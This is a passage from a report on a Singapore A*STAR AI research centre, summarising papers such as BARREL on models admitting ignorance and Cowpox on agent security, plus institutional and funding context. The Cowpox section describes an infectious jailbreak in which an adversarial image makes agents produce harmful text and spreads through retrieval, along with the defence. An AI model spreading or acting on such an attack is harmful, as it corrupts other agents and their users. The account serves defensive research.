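Yang and colleagues identified which training questions a model could answer by asking it each one repeatedly, with different prompts. They counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. They then had GPT-4 write examples of good reasoning. For known questions, the reasoning reaches the right answer, checks some alternatives and returns to it. For unknown questions, it goes through several candidates, finds too little evidence for any of them and ends with "I don't know". The team fine-tuned the model on these examples.

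The next stage of training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an admission of ignorance −0.5. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt scores 2p − 1 on average, which is better than −0.5 only when p is above 25%. If "I don't know" scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, any guess with some chance of being right would score better on average. In the experiments, models trained that way almost never admitted ignorance, even when they started from a version that had learned to.

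The team tested three models on 3,000 short factual questions. The table compares BARREL with ordinary GRPO, which gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

| Model and training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GRPO | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, BARREL | 40.7% | 29.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 28.7% | 0.0% | 71.3% | 28.7% |
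| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BARREL | 28.3% | 46.2% | 25.5% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 50.6% | 0.2% | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, BARREL | 50.5% | 29.9% | 19.6% | 71.5% |

BARREL lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 6.5 points and avoided almost half of its wrong answers. On the other two models, it avoided well over half of the wrong answers with almost no loss of accuracy. For the Llama model, Yang and colleagues instead emphasise a comparison with a version trained to copy the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. That version was right 38.4% of the time and scored 39.3% for reliability, so BARREL looks better on both measures.

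The reliability score somewhat overstates BARREL's performance. If A is the share of questions the model gets right and R the share it declines, the formula simplifies to A + R(1 − R), so declining can add as many as 25 points. If the Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO declined 29.7% of questions at random, regardless of whether it could answer them, its score would rise from 47.5% to about 54%. BARREL's 61.6% is still clearly higher. Accuracy on attempted questions is more informative, and BARREL got 58% of these right, against 47% for ordinary GRPO.

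The two R1-Distill models could answer only about 3% of a new set of much harder factual questions, and after BARREL training they usually said that they did not know. They also declined more than 96% of questions that have no answer. Their scores on a mathematics test barely changed. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short answers that a program could check by matching text. The experiments did not cover long reports or medical advice, which may mix things a model knows with things it does not.

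Four of BARREL's twelve authors were affiliated with the Centre, including Ong and the first author, Junxiao Yang, who was also at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The corresponding author was at Tsinghua.

### Stopping a jailbreak from spreading between agents

When agents share information, one compromised agent can corrupt others. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated system in which each agent keeps a small album of images and a short record of its conversations. In every round the agents pair up, and one sends its partner a question and an image from its album. It chooses the image using a retrieval program that scores how well each one fits the recent conversation. In an infectious jailbreak, an attacker plants an adversarial image that makes the model produce harmful text and also scores unusually well in retrieval, so agents keep choosing it and passing it on.

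Wu and colleagues start from an equation that resembles a model of an epidemic. If r is the infected share of agents, β the chance that an infected agent infects its partner and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a round, then

dr/dt = βr(1 − r)/2 − γr

When β is greater than 2γ, the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three quarters of the agents stay infected. When β is less than 2γ, the infection dies out. A defence therefore has to lower β or raise γ.

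Cowpox requires only a few protected agents. Protecting every agent could be expensive, and in an open system many of them may belong to other people. Each protected agent uses a language model to check its own answers for harmful content. When it finds some, it makes a "cure" for the image responsible. The cure is an image that scores slightly higher in retrieval than the infected one but leads to a normal answer. The agent can make it by altering the infected image or starting from a harmless one. Other agents then retrieve the cure instead of the infected image and pass it on in the same way, with no change to their software.

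The inspector does not have to be very accurate. It missed 12.5% of cases in a single check, but a protected agent usually encounters the infected image several times, so it has more than one chance to catch it.

The team proved that the share of infected agents falls to zero in the long run if a cure converts infected agents faster than the infected image converts cured ones. To simplify the system, they assumed that agents remember their conversations indefinitely and almost never recover on their own. The proof does not cover how many agents become infected before the share falls.

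Wu and colleagues also argue that a suitable cure exists for any infected image. The attacker needs an image that both scores well in retrieval and triggers harmful output, while the defender can search for a high score alone and so has more images to choose from. This argument is less conclusive than the result about recovery, because a cure must also be harmless, and the evidence that searching for high scores produces harmless images is experimental. Even if a cure exists, a protected agent may not find it in time.

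In the main experiments, 4 of 128 agents had the Cowpox defence. Across four versions of the attack, between 94% and 99% of agents were infected at round 50 without Cowpox, and at most about 3% with it. Before the agents recovered, however, the infection reached between 55% and 78% of them at its peak, and by round 32 at least 84% had been infected at some point. Protecting 16 agents instead of 4 lowered the peak to about 40%. Cowpox is therefore better at ending an outbreak than at preventing one, and infected agents could still do harm before they recover if they are able to make payments or delete files.

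The team also tested an attacker who captured the cure and used it to make a new infected image. The second outbreak was much smaller than the first, because the cure already scored so well that it was hard for a new image to beat it and still trigger harmful output. All the agents shared one vision-language model in one simulated environment, and the main comparison was with no defence. Wu and colleagues expect that both the attack and the defence would need changes in systems that work differently. They also found that the agents' conversations can become repetitive when a few cures spread.

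Yutong Wu of Nanyang Technological University was Cowpox's first author. Two of the eight authors, Guo Qing and corresponding author Zhang Jie, were at the Centre. Singapore's national funding initiative for large language models supported both Cowpox and HyPO.

The Centre's red-teaming papers from 2026 found that current safeguards still leave language models and agents open to manipulation.

### Watermarks, deepfakes and image generators

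The Centre's researchers also work on the misuse of generated images. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies where an image came from, and it is less useful if it disappears when someone crops or edits the picture. *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, describes a way to train watermarking programs to handle such changes using masks, which mark out areas of an image. During training, one program adds a watermark to the image, keeps it only inside a randomly chosen mask and restores the original pixels everywhere else. A second program learns to find the watermarked area and read the watermark. The masks range from the whole image to rectangles, irregular patches and the outlines of objects, so the training covers both complete and partial watermarks.

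Zhou's work on tracing and detecting deepfakes addresses some of the many fakes that carry no watermark. EraseAnything, another paper in A*STAR's 2025 list, describes a way to remove sensitive concepts from an image generator before it produces images, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Daiheng Gao was first author, and Zhang Jie was the only Centre scientist among the nine authors.

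## The 2026 reorganisation and the Centre's place in Singapore

On 1 July 2026, A*STAR merged its Institute for Infocomm Research and its Institute of High Performance Computing to form IAIC, which covers AI, data, simulation, and quantum and high-performance computing. A*STAR said IAIC would help turn research into applications for industry and the public sector. Existing projects continued under the new name.

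The merger gave many of the Centre's scientists a single home institute. It also placed the Centre, which does basic research, inside an institute with an applied mission. IAIC has six research departments, which A*STAR calls chapters, and research directors for sectors such as healthcare and semiconductors. The Centre is outside these departments, as is the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS), where Zhou's deepfake team works.

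IAIC also has a separate department for safety and security, under Marcus Tan. A*STAR's *Research Capabilities* describes the department's work as applied research on AI safety, governance frameworks and red-teaming, along with cybersecurity for companies, mobile networks, drones and humanoid robots. The department also works on scams and misinformation, which seems to overlap with CATOS. It plans to license technology and create start-ups, while the Centre mainly publishes papers. Both say they red-team AI systems.

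### From five pillars to four

The Centre still had five pillars in the spring of 2026, according to the site menu on A*STAR's *7 Papers Accepted at AI4X 2026*. By September, some staff had titles under the new pillars. A*STAR's *12 Papers Accepted at EMNLP 2026* lists Nancy Chen as head of the ethical and trustworthy AI group and Yin Haiyan as leader of a team on agents. Judging by their subjects, the old and new pillars correspond roughly as follows:

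| Earlier pillar | Nearest present pillar |
|---|---|
| Artificial General Intelligence | Agentic Super Intelligence |
| AI for Science | AI for Transdisciplinary Science |
| Resilient & Safe AI | Ethical and Trustworthy AI |
| Theory and Optimisation in AI | Optimisation in AI |
| Sustainable AI | None |

Sustainable AI no longer has its own pillar, although the Centre's scientists still publish on smaller datasets and faster models. The timing is a little odd, because the government had made resource-efficient AI a national research priority in January 2026.

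"Super intelligence" is a bold name for the agent pillar, because in AI safety the term usually means AI that far exceeds people at all kinds of intellectual work. A*STAR's *Agentic Super Intelligence (ASI)* describes the pillar more modestly, as research on increasingly capable agents, and says that superintelligence has not been achieved. The research covers how agents can work with people and with each other, transfer skills between fields, predict events in the physical and social world, and check their own reasoning and correct mistakes before they act.

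Some of these aims are in tension, since A*STAR wants the agents to be both self-improving and controllable. Its description of the earlier pillar, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, went further and included autonomy for agents "to set their own goals". An agent that checks its own work might catch ordinary errors, but if its goals were wrong, its checks could be wrong in the same way. Outside oversight would still matter, and much of that work falls under the ethical and trustworthy pillar.

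### The ethical and trustworthy agenda

A*STAR's *Ethical and Trustworthy AI* sets out five areas of research, or "thrusts", and lists questions for each. The pillar is broader than the old one on resilience and safety, and draws on law, public policy and the cognitive and social sciences. The Centre has published a good deal in some of these areas and little or nothing in others, at least at the main machine learning conferences.

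In the first thrust, on values, the Centre wants to find out what values a model has learned, how people and AI systems change each other's values over time, and what an AI should do when values conflict. It also plans to evaluate models across languages and cultures. The existing work on gender bias and preference training is relevant, but it mostly assumes that someone has already decided which answers are better, and it does not settle whose preferences should count.

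The second thrust, on collaboration between people and AI, includes work on how a model can convey its uncertainty so that people know when to overrule it. BARREL, which trains models to say "I don't know", partly addresses this. A harder problem is how to keep people who come to rely on AI from losing the judgement they need to oversee it. The Centre plans laboratory and field experiments with human participants. No such experiments appear in A*STAR's summaries of the 75 papers it listed for ICML 2025, NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026.

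The third thrust, measurement, has the most published results. They include many tests of models under attack, methods for achieving fairness without demographic data, and methods for training models on data that stays with its owners. It is still unclear how far such measurements generalise, and who should decide between accuracy, fairness and privacy when they conflict.

The fourth thrust is safeguards for agents. The Centre wants guardrails on everything an agent takes in, remembers and does, with controls for permissions and for whether an action can be reversed. It has published results on finding failures, including two ICML 2026 papers on red-teaming models with web search and models in long conversations. The Cowpox defence works in simulation. How to monitor deployed agents that the Centre did not build and cannot retrain is still mostly an open question.

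Governance, the fifth thrust, is the least developed in the Centre's publications. Its questions include how an auditor can certify a model without inspecting its training data or weights, and who is accountable when an AI research agent reports a finding. A*STAR says the Centre works with national and international standards, but none of the 75 papers is mainly about auditing or certification.

### More capable agents and new materials

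Much of the Centre's research is meant to make AI more useful, and safety is a secondary aim or not an aim at all. MermaidFlow, a 2025 workshop paper that A*STAR highlighted under the old general intelligence pillar, is about designing workflows for agents. In a workflow, one model might write a program, another test it and a third fix the errors. Language models can design workflows, but those they write directly as code often break.

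MermaidFlow instead writes each workflow as a diagram in Mermaid, a simple text language for flowcharts. A compiler checks that the diagram is valid. An evolutionary search looks for workflows that perform better, following rules that keep them valid. A*STAR says the method works with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and costs only a few dollars.

*MermaidFlow* (2025) reports an average score of 80.75% on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, with scores ranging from 55.42% on a set of hard mathematics problems to 92.87% on a programming test. It reports consistent improvements over single agents, hand-designed teams and other automatic designers. The paper's subtitle calls the search "safety-constrained", which here means that the workflow is well formed, although a well-formed workflow could still carry out a harmful task.

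The Centre's science research includes a method for designing composite materials. In August 2026, A*STAR announced "Ordinal-aware Material AI in Nature Communications". This appears to be the work that *Learning ORDER-Aware Multimodal Representations for Composite Materials Design* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) described earlier that year. Xinyao Li did the work as an intern at the Centre, and Qian Hangwei and Tsang were co-authors.

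A carbon-fibre composite consists of carbon fibres set in a material such as epoxy. Its strength depends on how much fibre it contains, how well the fibres line up, and exactly where they lie. A table of averages does not capture the fibres' positions, so the team trained a model on both tables and microscope-style images. They started from CLIP, the vision-language model that the Centre's scientists also use in their work on adversarial attacks.

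CLIP's usual training brings matching pairs together and pushes all other pairs apart equally. Suppose three materials have strengths of 50, 52 and 90. The usual training treats the second and third as equally wrong matches for the first, although an engineer would find the second nearly as good as the first. The team's method, ORDER, adds another objective that places materials with similar properties close together. The two objectives can conflict, so one version of ORDER adjusts the balance between them during training.

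Materials data is scarce, and the team's carbon-fibre dataset had only 436 combinations of fibre content and alignment. ORDER can also train without measured properties, using a standard physical formula to rank the materials approximately. It was the most accurate method at matching tables with images in most of the retrieval tests. Its wrong matches also had properties closer to the correct ones than those of an earlier method, which is useful to an engineer looking for several candidates to test. The team simulated the carbon-fibre data, so good results on it do not show that a real material would perform as predicted.

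### Counting the papers

The Centre's conference lists show fewer papers at NeurIPS but more at ICML. A*STAR announced *26 Papers Accepted at NeurIPS 2024*, then listed 14 papers in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Its ICML list grew from 16 papers in 2025 to 28 in 2026. The combined total rose from 30 to 39 between those two years, so the fall at NeurIPS does not show a general decline. Across all conferences in 2026, the headlines in A*STAR's news archive add up to 104 papers, if each headline without a number counts as one.

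The number of safety papers among these depends on how safety is defined. The count below includes papers whose title or A*STAR summary shows they are mainly about attacks on AI models, defences against them, harmful or false output, removing unwanted knowledge from a model, or watermarking. The wider count adds papers about predicting a model's errors, measuring its uncertainty, or matching it to people's preferences.

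| List | Papers | Safety | Safety, wider count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| ICLR 2026 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| ICML 2026 | 28 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 75 | 19 | 24 |

About a quarter of the papers are about safety, or a third by the wider count. Nine of the 19 safety papers are about altered inputs or objects that make a model misperceive something, such as a patch that confuses a car's depth sensor. Seven are about language models or agents. Safety's share fell from 10 of 30 papers in 2025 to 9 of 45 in 2026, as the Centre published more on other subjects. These numbers are small, and classifying a few borderline papers differently would change them. The lists also leave out the language conferences ACL and EMNLP, where the ethical and trustworthy group publishes some of its work.

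Some of the papers A*STAR lists may have had little input from the Centre. None of the 28 first authors on its ICML 2026 list is among the 15 scientists and engineers it congratulates. Thirteen of the first authors are current or former students at the Centre, and the rest are not marked as connected with it. This is partly because the first author in this field is usually the person who did most of the work, and is often a student. But on three of the papers, the only person marked as connected with the Centre is Ong, who is also a professor at Nanyang.

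*SPIRAL*, on A*STAR's list *17 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026*, is an example of shared work. Its researchers trained language models by having them play games against themselves, which improved their scores on reasoning tests by up to 10%. Its twelve authors include one scientist at the Centre, Cheston Tan, and one former researcher there. *SPIRAL* (2025) acknowledges funders including the Cooperative AI Foundation and the US defence research agency DARPA, but not A*STAR. Another paper on the list, about measuring whether a language model has really forgotten some data, is connected to the Centre only through a current student and a former researcher.

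A*STAR also revises the lists. It later added a paper co-authored by Nancy Chen to *27 Papers Accepted at ICML 2026*, and the total in *16 Papers Accepted at ICLR 2026* rose to 17 when Chen was added to the list of scientists. Chen was already on the Centre's early staff list, so these may be corrections. Either way, a small year-to-year rise may reflect a change in whose papers A*STAR counts, and the latest NeurIPS total could still grow.

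### Singapore's AI safety bodies

The government's main body for AI safety is the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University does the institute's technical work in partnership with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the digital regulator. Singapore AISI's *About Us* explains that IMDA has overall responsibility, sets baseline policy and represents the institute abroad. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the Digital Trust Centre with a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022.

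The Singapore AISI tests how well AI works across languages and cultures, and how agents behave. It worked with its Korean counterpart to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks, and with its Canadian counterpart to check whether language models used as judges are consistent across languages. It also studies emotional dependence on AI. These interests are close to the Centre's new agenda, but the AISI's descriptions of its joint tests do not mention the Centre, and there is no known link between the tests and the Centre's staff.

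Some links are less direct. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists two A*STAR projects as relevant to the AISI, one on testing and repairing unfair AI and the other on verifying reinforcement learning. It does not name the part of A*STAR responsible, so it is unclear whether they involve the Centre. Kwok-Yan Lam and the Centre's Zhang Jie both co-wrote the ICML 2026 paper on models with web search. Lam is apparently the same person who represented the AISI at an international meeting in 2025.

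The Centre has clearer ties to AI Singapore, which funds research and helps organisations adopt AI. Besides the Robust AI Grand Challenge, AI Singapore has published details of a materials project led by Tsang, with co-investigators from other A*STAR institutes and Nanyang. *Design Beyond What You Know* describes a plan to use generative AI to find lighter alloys and composites, with prototypes suitable for "dual-use applications", which usually means civilian and military uses.

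The Centre's closest ties are with the universities, which supply many of its students and co-authors and employ some of its leaders.

In January 2026 the Centre held its own safety event, one of 40 during Singapore AI Research Week. The listed topics for A*STAR's *Foundations for Trustworthy and Safe Intelligence Workshop* included robust learning, privacy, reliable generative models and responsible deployment, but not agents, which became central to the Centre's agenda later in the year.

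### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical research on AI safety. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Cheston Tan, then at the Centre, was a contributor, with his affiliation listed only as A*STAR. Contributors took part as individuals, so his involvement is little evidence of the Centre's influence as an organisation. Luke Ong, a member of the planning committee, is a different person from the Centre's adviser.

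Two other contributors had written papers with the Centre's scientists. Minlie Huang of Tsinghua University co-wrote BARREL, and Bryan Low of the National University of Singapore has co-written papers on choosing training data.

The second meeting, in May 2026, led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which added society's resilience to AI failures and misuse as a fourth area. Its only contributor with an A*STAR affiliation, Tan Yong Khiam, also works at Nanyang and is not on the Centre's recent conference lists. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs, being able to interrupt it, and keeping groups of agents stable. The Centre's plans for permissions and guardrails overlap with these principles, and Cowpox addresses one way a group of agents can fail.

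According to the 2026 document, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them. This limits what a centre that mainly develops new methods can achieve, but the Centre's governance thrust could help provide those reasons if it produces standards that buyers and auditors adopt.

*AI Governance in Singapore*, by Concordia AI, presents the country as an example of how a small state can shape safety norms without building the largest models. Concordia, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, is not a detached observer, because its staff helped to write the 2026 Consensus.

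### The national research plan

Singapore will spend more than S$1 billion on public AI research from 2025 to 2030. *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), divides the plan into fundamental research, applied research and talent. The fundamental research part will pay for new research centres of excellence in subjects including responsible AI, resource-efficient AI and general-purpose AI.

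These subjects closely match what the Centre already does. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, Teo (2026) said that public research institutions would host the new centres, which would work on long-term questions and share their discoveries openly. She mentioned A*STAR for its work with Changi Airport and manufacturers and for its language models, but did not name the Centre. The Centre could host one of the new centres, work with them, or compete with them for the same researchers.

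In February 2026 He Ting Ru, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the government would divide the money between the three parts of the plan, and on what principles. She was seeking information more than criticising, but the question was fair because a large sum had been announced without a public breakdown. MDDI (2026) replied that the funding was meant to sustain long-term investment, create value in high-impact areas and keep Singapore's research and talent competitive. It also mentioned the need to respond to new opportunities. The division matters to the Centre because its work best fits the funding for fundamental research.
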